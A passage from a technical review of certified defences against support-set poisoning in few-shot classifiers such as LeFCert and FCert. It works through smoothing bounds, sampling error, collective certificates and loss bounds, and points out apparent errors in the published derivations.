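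A zero-shot classifier with 84% accuracy on the bird photographs would match LeFCert's result in the table at $T = 3$. At $T = 5$, LeFCert scores 0% on every dataset, so any zero-shot classifier with accuracy above 0% would do better.

CLIP may well reach such accuracies in tasks with only five classes. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, it chose the correct human action out of 101 for 61.4% of inputs without using any support samples. Choosing among five random actions is much easier. If CLIP ranks the true action fifth among the 101, there is an 85% chance that none of the four actions ranked above it is among the other four options. If the true action ranked fifth in every error, accuracy in 5-way tasks would be 0.614 + 0.386 × 0.85, or about 94%. This is only a rough estimate from another dataset, but it would exceed LeFCert's certified accuracy at $T = 3$ on tieredImageNet and on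 the birds.

The weight of 25 is another reason to suspect that the text largely determines how images are classified. In the worked example, the text accounts for more than three quarters of the gap between the classes. If real tasks are similar, a classifier that gets 98% of queries right with this score could probably do nearly as well with the text alone. Lai and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they removed the text from the score, but they did not report a test of the text without the support samples, so it is unclear how much those samples contribute.

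The case for LeFCert is stronger when the class names are informative but not sufficient, for example when a laboratory sorts cells into types whose names rarely appeared in the encoder's training data. If the names are meaningless codes, the text term only adds noise. It is hard to tell whether the citation networks fit this case, because GraphCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on them could be well below CLIP's on images. But at $T = 4$ in the main test, LeFCert certified only 27% of queries on Cora and 25% on CiteSeer, not far above the 20% that guessing would get right.

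LeFCert also gives up part of the protection that text could provide, because the support samples determine how much weight the text gets. In the worked example, suppose the attacker replaces three of the five photographs of the predicted class with pictures of cars. If the cars are at a distance of 0.80 from the query and 0.85 from the class name, the predicted class's score rises to 0.80 + 25 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 15.68. This exceeds the rival's 14.84, so the label changes even though the query still matches the right class name better than the rival's.

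A fixed weight would avoid this. The following score is not a published method:

$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} d_i^c + \mu\, u^c$$

The attacker can then change only the first term, which always lies between 0 and 2. The label is safe against any number of altered samples if $\mu(u^c - u^{\hat y}) > 2$ for every rival class $c$. Even with smaller gaps, the label may withstand more altered samples than either FCert or LeFCert can certify. In the worked example, a weight of $\mu = 18$ gives the text about the same influence as it has in LeFCert. With four altered samples, the worst case is three in the predicted class and one in the rival. The predicted class then scores at most 2 + 12.60 = 14.60 and the rival at least 0.70 + 14.04 = 14.74, so the label is safe, whereas LeFCert can certify it against at most two altered samples.

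This is consistent with the earlier ceiling of one half, which applies only to rules that do not use the class names. Increasing $\mu$ from 0 moves the method gradually from FCert towards zero-shot classification. A user could choose $\mu$ by measuring accuracy on labelled queries from trusted sources.

### Capping the size of each change

The certificates so far cover attackers who can change an image without limit, for example by replacing a sparrow with a car. Lai and colleagues also consider an attacker who can alter $T$ support samples but must keep each altered image $x'$ within a distance $r$ of the original $x$, so that $\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r$, where each image is treated as a vector of pixel values. This is closer to a clean-label attack.

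A limit on the pixels is useful only if it also limits the feature vector. Ordinary encoders offer no useful limit of this kind, which is why feature collision works. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, obtained one through randomised smoothing. They add random Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, compute the feature vector, and average over the noise:

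$$\bar g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x + \eta)\big]$$

If the original encoder $g$ always produces vectors of length one, then

$$\lVert \bar g(x') - \bar g(x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x' - x\rVert, \qquad L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}} \approx \frac{0.80}{\sigma}$$

A function that satisfies such an inequality is called Lipschitz, and $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. The bound follows from how fast $\bar g$ changes when the image moves in a direction $w$ of length one. Moving the image slightly has the same effect as giving slightly more weight to noise that points along $w$, and so

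$$\partial_w\, \bar g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\eta)\,(\eta\cdot w)\big]$$

Since $g$ has length one, the length of this expression is at most $\mathbb{E}|\eta\cdot w|/\sigma^2$. The product $\eta \cdot w$ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has, so its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $L$. Pautov and colleagues note that a more obvious generalisation of the proof for single outputs would involve the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with the number of pixels.

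Lai and colleagues set $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, so altering a sample can move its smoothed feature vector by at most $Lr \approx 0.08$. This is a tight limit, since two vectors of length one can be as much as 2 apart. But smoothing also brings the classes closer together. If the noise makes an image's feature vectors point in many directions, their average is short. When all the averages are half their original length, the distances between them also halve, but the attacker can still move a vector by up to 0.08.

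Their variant LeFCert-L measures Euclidean distances between smoothed vectors, which can change by at most $Lr$ for an altered sample. To find the highest score an attacker can reach in a class, the method tries every set of $T$ samples, adds $Lr$ to their distances from the query and from the class name, and recomputes the trimmed sums. When $T$ is five out of ten samples, there are 252 sets to try.

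Because each distance can move only slightly, the trim count no longer limits how many altered samples the defence can tolerate. Even if the attacker alters every sample in a class, the class score moves by at most $Lr\,(K - 2m + \lambda u^c)$. With ten samples, $m = 4$ and the weight $\lambda = 0.4$ that Lai and colleagues use here, this is at most 0.22. A query whose two lowest scores differ by more than 0.45 therefore keeps its label even if the attacker alters the whole support set within the cap.

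### The cost of the noise

Adding noise to the images reduces accuracy, so Lai and colleagues tested another variant, LeFCert-LD, which passes each noisy image through a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) before computing its features.

| Dataset | Variant | Clean | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ | $T=7$ | $T=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Without denoising | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
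| CIFAR-FS | With denoising | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| tieredImageNet | Without denoising | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| tieredImageNet | With denoising | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| CUB200-2011 | Without denoising | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CUB200-2011 | With denoising | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Denoising helped a great deal on the larger images, raising certified accuracy on tieredImageNet at $T = 7$ from 0.08 to 0.48. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS, possibly because Lai and colleagues had to train their own diffusion model for its small images. For the other two datasets, they used an existing model trained on ImageNet. TieredImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so that model had probably been trained on the test classes and perhaps the test images, and results may be worse on unfamiliar images.

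At $T = 1$ and $T = 3$, plain LeFCert has higher certified accuracy than both variants on all three datasets, even though its guarantee covers attackers who replace images completely. On tieredImageNet at $T = 3$, its certified accuracy is 0.92 against any replacement, while the better variant reaches 0.74 against tiny changes. Smoothing is therefore useful only for budgets that plain LeFCert cannot cover. At those budgets, zero-shot classification is again the obvious alternative, and it places no limit on the size of the changes.

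The variants are also slow, because Lai and colleagues average over 1,000 noisy copies of each image. On tieredImageNet, they report 51 seconds without denoising and 3,678 seconds with it. These times are for ten tasks according to the table's caption but for one task according to the text, which seems more likely to be right. One task has 50 support samples and five queries, so it needs 55,000 noisy images, and denoising them in 3,678 seconds already means processing 15 images a second on a single graphics card. If the text is right, a task with denoising takes about an hour, compared with about half a second for plain LeFCert.

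### How small a change of 0.1 is

Whether $r = 0.1$ covers realistic attacks depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Lai and colleagues do not state. Scales from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1 are both common. The scale is probably not 0 to 255, because noise with $\sigma = 1$ would then be almost invisible and would hardly cause such a loss of accuracy.

Assume a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value changes by

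$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00026$$

This is about 0.07 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels per colour and so cannot record a change that small. The attacker could instead change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level each. If the values were on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker could change about 160 of them.

A change of length $r$ is far too small for the eye to detect, and far smaller than the changes known attacks make. Oldewage and colleagues let their attacker change each pixel by about 5% of its range. On an image of this size, the total change can have a length of about 19, almost 200 times $r$. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG would also usually change it by more than $r$.

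Raising $r$ does not solve the problem. With $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 19$, the bound $Lr$ is about 15, but vectors of length at most one are always within 2 of each other, so the certificate would guarantee nothing. Keeping the bound at 0.08 would require noise nearly 200 times as strong, which would destroy the image. The certificates of LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD are therefore weak evidence of protection against the clean-label attacks that motivate them.

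### Sampling error in the averaged vectors

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly. Lai and colleagues estimate it from $n = 1{,}000$ noisy copies, so the certificate needs an allowance for sampling error. Their appendix uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of $n$ independent numbers. If each number lies in an interval of width 2, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the average is within

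$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of its expected value. They conclude that the measured distance between two averaged feature vectors is within $t$ of the true distance.

This does not follow, because the distance between two averages is not the average of the distances. Suppose the noise is so strong that the features of two images point in random directions. In a space with many dimensions, any two such vectors are about 1.41 apart, and so is the average pair of noisy copies. But both smoothed vectors are zero, so the distance between them is 0. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in estimating the average distance between noisy copies, while the certificate depends on the distance between the smoothed vectors.

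A standard concentration bound for vectors of length one does cover this case. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the averaged vector is within

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt n}$$

of the true one. Lai and colleagues do not state their confidence level. With $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is 0.149 for each vector, so the distance between two of them could be off by 0.30. Their formula allows only 0.123. Both numbers exceed the 0.08 that the attacker can achieve, and the printed algorithm for the bounds contains no allowance for sampling error at all.

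Most of the certificates are probably correct, because the typical error is at most $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 0.03, for an averaged vector and at most about 0.045 for a distance. However, the published argument does not prove them at a stated confidence level.

Pautov and colleagues had already pointed out this difficulty and proposed a way around it. For a fixed prototype $p_c$, they compute two averages, $\hat g_1(x)$ and $\hat g_2(x)$, from separate noise samples and multiply the differences:

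$$\hat\xi = \big(\hat g_1(x) - p_c\big)\cdot\big(\hat g_2(x) - p_c\big)$$

Because the two averages are independent, the expected value of $\hat\xi$ equals $\lVert \bar g(x) - p_c\rVert^2$. In the example with random directions, the same method applied to two images would give a result close to 0, as it should. The product combines $n^2$ pairs of noise samples, but these pairs share samples, so the confidence interval has to be based on $n$ independent pairs.

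Their own certificate concerns perturbed queries, not poisoned support sets. They divide the distance from the smoothed query to the class boundary by $L$ to find how far the image can move before its label changes. If $p_1$ is the nearest prototype and $p_2$ the second nearest, their derivation gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert p_2 - \bar g(x)\rVert^2 - \lVert p_1 - \bar g(x)\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert p_2 - p_1\rVert}$$

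for this distance, but the theorem and the algorithm both print the denominator with $\lVert p_2 - p_1\rVert^2$. For prototypes 0.5 apart, the printed formula doubles the distance and therefore the certified radius. If their code follows the printed version, some of the published certificates are too large.

A simpler fix for poisoned support sets is to replace Euclidean distance with the inner product between the smoothed support vector and the query's ordinary feature vector $q$, which the attacker cannot change. The inner product $\bar g(x)\cdot q$ is the average of the numbers $g(x+\eta)\cdot q$, which all lie between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The same argument applies to the inner product with the class name's text vector. This variant of LeFCert has not been published, but it needs only a small change to the method.

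It also allows a sharper limit on the attacker. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, bound the cosine similarity between an image's clean feature vector and the smoothed vector of a perturbed copy. Their argument works for any fixed vector of length one. If a support sample has an inner product of $s$ with the query before the attack, then afterwards it is at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1+s}{2}\Big) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

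where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For $s = 0.8$, $r = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the attacker can lower the inner product only to 0.763, whereas the Lipschitz constant would allow 0.720. The two limits are nearly the same when $s$ is close to 0, so the gain is largest for samples that closely match the query.

Xia and colleagues also train a small denoiser and a feature correction, which make the smoothed encoder more stable without changing the encoder itself. They apply this to CLIP and two similar encoders. Their guarantee concerns perturbed inputs, as do the other smoothing certificates for vision-language models that *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reviews. A certificate for poisoned support samples would therefore still need the trimming step.

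The number of noise samples remains a practical obstacle. Under Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the sampling allowance for one inner product to 0.01 at $\alpha = 0.001$ requires about 150,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 1,000. At the speeds Lai and colleagues report for tieredImageNet, one task would take about two hours without denoising and more than six days with it.

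## From certified predictions to a bound on the error rate

A certificate concerns one query, but users often want to know how many of their predictions an attacker could make wrong. Certified accuracy, the share of test queries with correct and certified labels, answers this for the queries tested. For $N$ queries $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{CA}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i; D) = y_i \text{ and } T^*(x_i; D) \ge T\big]$$

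where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The queries counted here keep their correct labels under every attack within the budget, so only the others can be wrong. The error rate on these queries is therefore at most $1 - \mathrm{CA}(T)$, whatever the attacker does. For example, LeFCert had a certified accuracy of 0.92 on tieredImageNet at $T = 3$. An attacker who altered three samples in each task's support set could have made it mislabel at most 8% of the test queries, or 4 out of 50.

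Jia and colleagues instead define certified accuracy as the lowest accuracy that any attack within the budget can cause. The share of queries certified one by one is only a lower bound on this accuracy.

The 8% applies only to those 50 queries. A user is more likely to care about the expected error, which is the chance that the classifier mislabels a query from a new task. The expected loss differs from the expected error because a loss such as cross-entropy also penalises confidence in a wrong label.

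Certified accuracy constrains cross-entropy loss only weakly. If the classifier turns its scores into probabilities, a correct and certified label always has the highest probability, which is at least $1/C$. Its loss is then at most $\ln C$, or 1.61 for five classes. The loss on uncertified queries has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes could make the average loss very large.

### From the tested queries to new tasks

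Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert on ten random tasks with five queries each, and another ten tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a score can overstate the true one. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $\hat a$, the expected score is, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, no lower than

$$\hat a - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

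The table gives the amount to subtract at 95% confidence.

| Test | If all queries are independent | If only the tasks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| LeFCert, 10 tasks of 5 queries | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| FCert, 20 tasks of 5 queries | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The last column is safer because each task's average score counts as one data point. The five queries in a task share a support set, so one unusual photograph can spoil several certificates at once.

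With these deductions, LeFCert's 0.92 on tieredImageNet becomes 0.75 or 0.53, so the bound on the expected error under attack is 25% or 47% rather than 8%. FCert's 0.70 in the same test becomes 0.53 or 0.31.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when the accuracy is close to 1. For 46 successes in 50 independent trials, an exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit of 0.83 instead of 0.75. For ten independent tasks, a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality raises the lower limit from 0.53 to 0.57. The individual task scores would probably allow a better estimate, but Lai and colleagues tabulate only the averages.

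All these limits apply only to new tasks drawn in the same way as the old ones. Each task uses classes chosen at random from a fixed pool of 20 for CIFAR-FS, 30 for the bird photographs and 160 for tieredImageNet. Telling five species of warbler apart is harder than telling apart most random sets of five bird species, so an average over random tasks does not cover it.

A user who has some labelled queries of their own can measure certified accuracy on their own task instead. Once the support set is fixed, queries chosen at random are independent of one another, so each one counts. With the 500 queries of Lai and colleagues' single-task test, the deduction falls to 0.055. LeFCert's certified accuracy of 0.90 on CIFAR-FS at $T = 4$ then becomes 0.845 for new queries in that task, although this says nothing about other tasks. (Elsewhere they speak of 100 queries in total, which would make the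 deduction 0.12.)

### How many tasks it takes to separate two methods

Comparing two methods takes more data than evaluating one. The difference between their scores on a task lies between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a single score, so the deduction doubles to 0.77 for ten tasks. No gap between methods in the ten-task image tests is that large.

Most of these gaps are still unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-FS at $T = 3$, LeFCert certified 48 of the 50 queries and FCert 36. If both methods were tested on the same queries, FCert certified at most two that LeFCert did not. In the case least favourable to LeFCert, 14 queries were certified only by LeFCert and 2 only by FCert. If the methods were equally good and the queries independent, the probability of a split at least this uneven in LeFCert's favour would be about 0.2%.

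FCert's lead over partition voting on the same dataset is much weaker evidence. FCert certified 36 queries and partition voting certified 30, so the split among queries that only one method certified could be as even as 20 to 14. Chance alone would then produce a lead at least that large about one time in five.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, establishing a gap of $g$ at 95% confidence takes $2\ln(20)/g^2$ independent tasks, provided that the observed gap stays the same size.

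| Gap at $T = 3$ | Size | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeFCert over FCert, CIFAR-FS | 0.24 | 105 |
| LeFCert over FCert, birds | 0.18 | 185 |
| FCert over partition voting, CIFAR-FS | 0.12 | 417 |
| FCert over partition voting, tieredImageNet | 0.04 | 3,745 |

A test that uses the observed variation between tasks would usually need fewer tasks. Running even the largest number here is feasible. On tieredImageNet, Lai and colleagues report 5.33 seconds per ten tasks for FCert and 7.40 for partition voting, so 3,745 tasks would take about 80 minutes for the two methods together. Liang and colleagues averaged their results over 10,000 tasks in their 2022 tests of mislabelled support samples.

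### One poisoned support set for all queries

Certifying queries one by one can also make an attack look worse than it is. Suppose an attacker could flip the label of a sparrow query by altering two sparrow photographs, or that of a finch query by altering two finch photographs. With a total budget of 2, the attacker cannot do both. The count of individual certificates nevertheless treats both labels as lost, because it lets the attacker choose a new poisoned support set for every query:

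$$\max_{D'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i; D') \ne y_i\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{D'}\, \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i; D') \ne y_i\big]$$

Here $D'$ ranges over all support sets within the budget. The left-hand side is the error rate that a real attacker can cause with one poisoned set. A collective certificate bounds this error rate directly.

Jia and colleagues derived a certificate of this kind for the variant of nearest-neighbour voting in which every sample within a fixed radius of the query votes. It applies to a group of queries that all have different predicted labels. For each query, let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the predicted label and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who alters $T$ samples can do two things:

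- They can move false samples close to a query, which gives the runner-up up to $T$ extra votes. The proof allows the same false samples to help the attacker on every query in the group.
- They can move honest samples away, which removes votes for the predicted label. These removals cannot be shared, because each honest sample votes for one label and the queries have different predicted labels.

The attacker must therefore remove at least $s_a - s_b - T$ of a query's votes to flip it, and the removals over the whole group cannot exceed $T$. The worst-case attack starts with the queries that need the fewest removals.

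In the bird task, take five queries, one predicted for each species, and suppose that each has all five votes of its species and none for any other. If ties go to the attacker, the two ways of counting give these results:

| Altered samples in total | Removals needed per query | Queries certified one by one | Queries certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
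| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the individual count, an attacker who alters three samples could flip any one of the five labels. Flipping two would take four altered samples, so at least four labels stay the same.

The argument fails for the $k$ nearest neighbours, because a false sample can push out the farthest neighbour and so remove a vote for the predicted label, even if the attacker has not altered any of that label's samples.

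A group can have at most $C$ queries, since their labels must differ. Jia and colleagues divide a larger test set into groups and average the results, which gives the attacker the full budget again in every group. They first set aside the queries that are already safe individually and those that no grouping can make safe. They then build each group from the remaining queries by taking the one with the largest margin for each label. On MNIST, with 1,000 altered training images, the joint certificate raised certified accuracy by 15.1%.

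*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a collective certificate for bagging that works with any type of voter. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves a faster lower bound for future work.

### Splitting the budget between classes

In LeFCert-C, the collective version of LeFCert, Lai and colleagues list every way of dividing a total budget of $T$ altered samples among the $C$ classes, with $T^c$ in class $c$. The list is short because a few-shot task has few classes. With five classes and $T = 4$, there are only 70 ways to divide the whole budget. For each division, they count the queries whose certificate fails. If the largest count is $B$, an attacker can change at most $B$ of the $N$ labels, so at least $N - B$ stay the same.

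According to the printed algorithm, a query with predicted label $\hat y$ loses its certificate when

$$\overline R^{\hat y}(T^{\hat y}) > \min_{c \ne \hat y} \underline R^{c}(T - T^{\hat y})$$

where $\overline R$ and $\underline R$ are the highest and lowest scores that the attacker can reach. This condition gives every rival class all of the budget that is left after the predicted class. In the division under test, class $c$ has only $T^c$ altered samples, so the condition should be

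$$\overline R^{\hat y}(T^{\hat y}) \ge \min_{c \ne \hat y} \underline R^{c}(T^{c})$$

Suppose the attacker alters one finch and one wren. For a sparrow query, the printed condition tests the finches as if two of them were altered, then tests the wrens the same way. It can even count a query as lost under the division in which the attacker alters nothing.

The mistake makes the condition too cautious. Except for exact ties, which it treats as safe, the printed condition counts every query that the corrected one would count, and sometimes more. This is because $T^c$ can never exceed $T - T^{\hat y}$, and a rival's lowest score can only fall as the number of alterations grows. If the code follows the printed version, the published scores for LeFCert-C are probably lower than the method could prove.

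The corrected condition would still overstate the damage, because $B$ counts lost certificates rather than errors. An attacker who alters two sparrow photographs alters the same two for every query, but the bounds are computed for each query as if the attacker had chosen the two photographs whose alteration would most harm that query's prediction.

The table gives certified accuracy at $T = 4$ in the single-task test.

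| Dataset | FCert, query by query | LeFCert, query by query | LeFCert-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Cora | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| CiteSeer | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The last two columns describe the same classifier, so the difference between them comes entirely from the proof. The difference is largest where many queries fall just short of an individual certificate. On CIFAR-FS there was little room for improvement.

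Lai and colleagues also report a 154% improvement of LeFCert-C over FCert on CIFAR-FS, but this compares a collective count with an individual one. Of the 0.57 gain, the label text accounts for 0.53 and the collective count for 0.04. FCert could also use the collective count, since it gives the same labels as LeFCert with a text weight of zero.

The collective score can be extended to new queries in the same task. Replacing one query changes the largest count by at most one, so McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, gives the same deduction of 0.055 for 500 queries. On CIFAR-FS, this lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.885. This extension is not in the preprint.

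A collective certificate suits a user who cares about the total number of errors, such as someone who labels thousands of bird photographs to estimate population sizes. It is less suitable when an attacker may want one particular photograph mislabelled, because the attacker can use the whole budget on that photograph and the certificate does not identify which labels would remain unchanged. Listing the ways to divide the budget among classes also brings no benefit under a per-class budget, because the attacker already has $T$ alterations in every class.

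### Bounds on the loss

An older approach, from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), bounds the average loss without certifying any labels. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ false samples to $n$ clean ones. The user then removes outliers by discarding every sample outside a feasible set $\mathcal F$ (for example, every sample too far from the centre of its class) and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

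The classifier has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and minimises the hinge loss

$$\ell(w; x, y) = \max(0,\, 1 - y\, w^\top x)$$

where $w$ is the weight vector. A wrong label always has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

The bound compares the trained classifier $\hat w$ with any other classifier $w$. If the filter keeps all the clean samples, then

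$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\hat w; x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(w; x, y)$$

where the sums run over the clean samples. Training chooses the classifier with the smallest total loss on the clean and false samples together, so the total for $\hat w$ is no larger than the total for $w$. False samples that pass the filter add at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss in $\mathcal F$ to the total for $w$. Since losses are never negative, the loss of $\hat w$ on the clean samples alone cannot be larger than its total.

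Suppose some classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in the feasible set. If an attacker adds 3% false samples, the trained classifier's loss on the clean data is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, and its error rate on that data is at most 11%.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for the $w$ that gives the lowest bound. Their algorithm alternates between finding the most damaging feasible sample for the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to that sample. The samples it finds also form an attack, which shows how close a real attacker can get to the bound.

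Applying this bound to the loss on new data requires two assumptions. The clean training set must be large enough for the training loss to be close to the loss on new data, and the filter must not remove clean samples that matter. The first assumption fails in few-shot learning, because a linear probe can fit all 25 support samples and still mislabel new queries. The second is doubtful too, since a filter that drops 30% of the data removes one or two of five photographs. Jia and colleagues add that such a bound cannot show that the label of a particular query stays the same.

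The filter protects much better when it is based on the true class centres, which no real user knows. With such a filter, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% for telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, even with 30% false samples added. When they computed the centres from the poisoned data instead, an attack with 30% false samples moved the centres and raised the error to 40%. They could still certify resilience with this more realistic filter for up to 5% false samples.

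Someone using CLIP for few-shot learning may be able to avoid this problem by discarding images too far from the text vector of their class name. An attacker could not move this filter but could still choose the most damaging images that pass it.

Some datasets are vulnerable to poisoning even when the filter knows the true centres. Adding 3% false samples to a dataset of IMDB film reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features, which gives the attacker many ways to do damage inside the feasible set.

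In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) then designed attacks to get past five common filters. These filters discard samples that are far from their class centre, far from that centre along the line between the two class centres, far from their nearest neighbours, poorly fitted by a first classifier, or outside the main directions of variation. With 3% false samples, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam detection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews.

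Some of the false samples are placed close together, so a filter that looks for isolated samples does not detect them, even if the whole cluster is far from the honest data. For the other filters, Koh and colleagues search for the most damaging samples that stay just within the limits. One of their methods picks a bad classifier that fits the training data well, then searches for false samples that make training produce it. Those samples have a low loss under the poisoned classifier, so discarding samples with a high loss does not remove them.

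These results are consistent with the 2017 bound, which already accounts for every attack inside the feasible set. Koh and colleagues report that the filters stopped every existing attack they tried, but their results show that the feasible set can still be large enough to contain a damaging attack.

### Attackers who adapt as data arrive

The attackers discussed so far poison the data once, before the user builds the classifier. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider a system that updates its parameters with every new sample. Each sample is false with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker sees the current parameters before choosing a false sample, and tries to maximise the average damage over a long run.

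Write $\theta$ for the current parameters, $\theta'$ for the parameters after the next update, and $\ell(\theta)$ for the damage at $\theta$. Bose and colleagues prove that for any function $h$ of the parameters, the long-run average damage is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\, z}\; \Big\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb E\big[h(\theta')\big] - h(\theta) \Big\}$$

where $z$ is the attacker's sample. The proof assumes that the process settles into a steady state, in which the rises and falls of $h$ cancel out on average. Adding the expected change in $h$ to the damage then leaves the long-run average the same, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. Each choice of $h$ gives a valid bound, so the user can look for the one that gives the lowest.

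Their simplest case is estimating a mean. The estimate moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new sample,

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\, z_t$$

and the damage is its squared distance from the true mean $\mu$. The attacker's samples must lie within some distance $\rho$ of $\mu$, for instance because the user rejects anything farther away. Without such a limit there would be no bound on the damage, as with the plain mean.

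Bose and colleagues choose a quadratic $h$, which turns the search for the best bound into a convex optimisation problem. In one dimension it can be solved by hand. Let $u = \theta - \mu$ be the current error and $s^2$ the variance of the honest samples. However the attacker chooses the false sample, the expected squared error after the next update is at most

$$(1-\eta)^2u^2 + 2\eta(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\rho\,|u| + \eta^2\big(\varepsilon\rho^2 + (1-\varepsilon)s^2\big)$$

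In the steady state, the average squared error is the same before and after an update. Call it $M^2$. The average of $|u|$ is at most $M$, and solving the resulting inequality for $M$ gives

$$M \le b + \sqrt{b^2 + v}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\rho}{2-\eta}, \qquad v = \frac{\eta\,\big(\varepsilon\rho^2 + (1-\varepsilon)s^2\big)}{2-\eta}$$

The table uses $\eta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 5\%$, $\rho = 3$ and $s = 1$.

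| Attacker | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.053 |
| Always sends $\mu + 3$ | 0.095 |
| Sends $\mu + 3$ or $\mu - 3$, whichever increases the current error | about 0.11 |
| Upper bound for any attacker | 0.124 |

Watching the estimate helps the attacker because it sometimes falls below the true mean by chance. An adaptive attacker then pushes it further away, whereas one who always sends $\mu + 3$ would push it back towards the true mean.

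As $\eta$ gets smaller, the bound on $M$ approaches $\varepsilon\rho$, the share of false samples times the largest distance the attacker can use. The earlier limit of $2T/K$ on how far a prototype of unit-length vectors can move has the same form, with a share of $T/K$ and a distance of 2.

Bose and colleagues also add random noise to each update as a defence and report that it greatly reduced the error in a 20-dimensional test. This is hard to reconcile with their certificate for mean estimation, in which extra noise can only increase the bound.

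Bose and colleagues derive a similar certificate for linear classifiers trained on the hinge loss. They tested it on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and the loss under the attacks they tried always stayed below the certified limit. The guarantee covers the average loss over a long run, so it does not protect any single label. They leave deep networks for future work.

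The certificates for trimmed distances hold against an adaptive attacker, even if the user keeps replacing old support photographs with new ones, as long as at most $T$ of the current photographs are false. The proof of Wang and colleagues covers every support set within $T$ alterations, so it does not matter when the attacker chose the alterations or what they had seen by then. But if each new photograph is false with a fixed probability, as Bose and colleagues assume, the number of false photographs will sometimes exceed $T$. An attacker who can see the support set could wait for that to happen.

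## When the encoder or the query is attacked as well

The certificates for trimmed distances assume that nobody has tampered with the query or the encoder that computes the feature vectors. An attacker who can tamper with either may not need to change the support set.

### A compromised encoder

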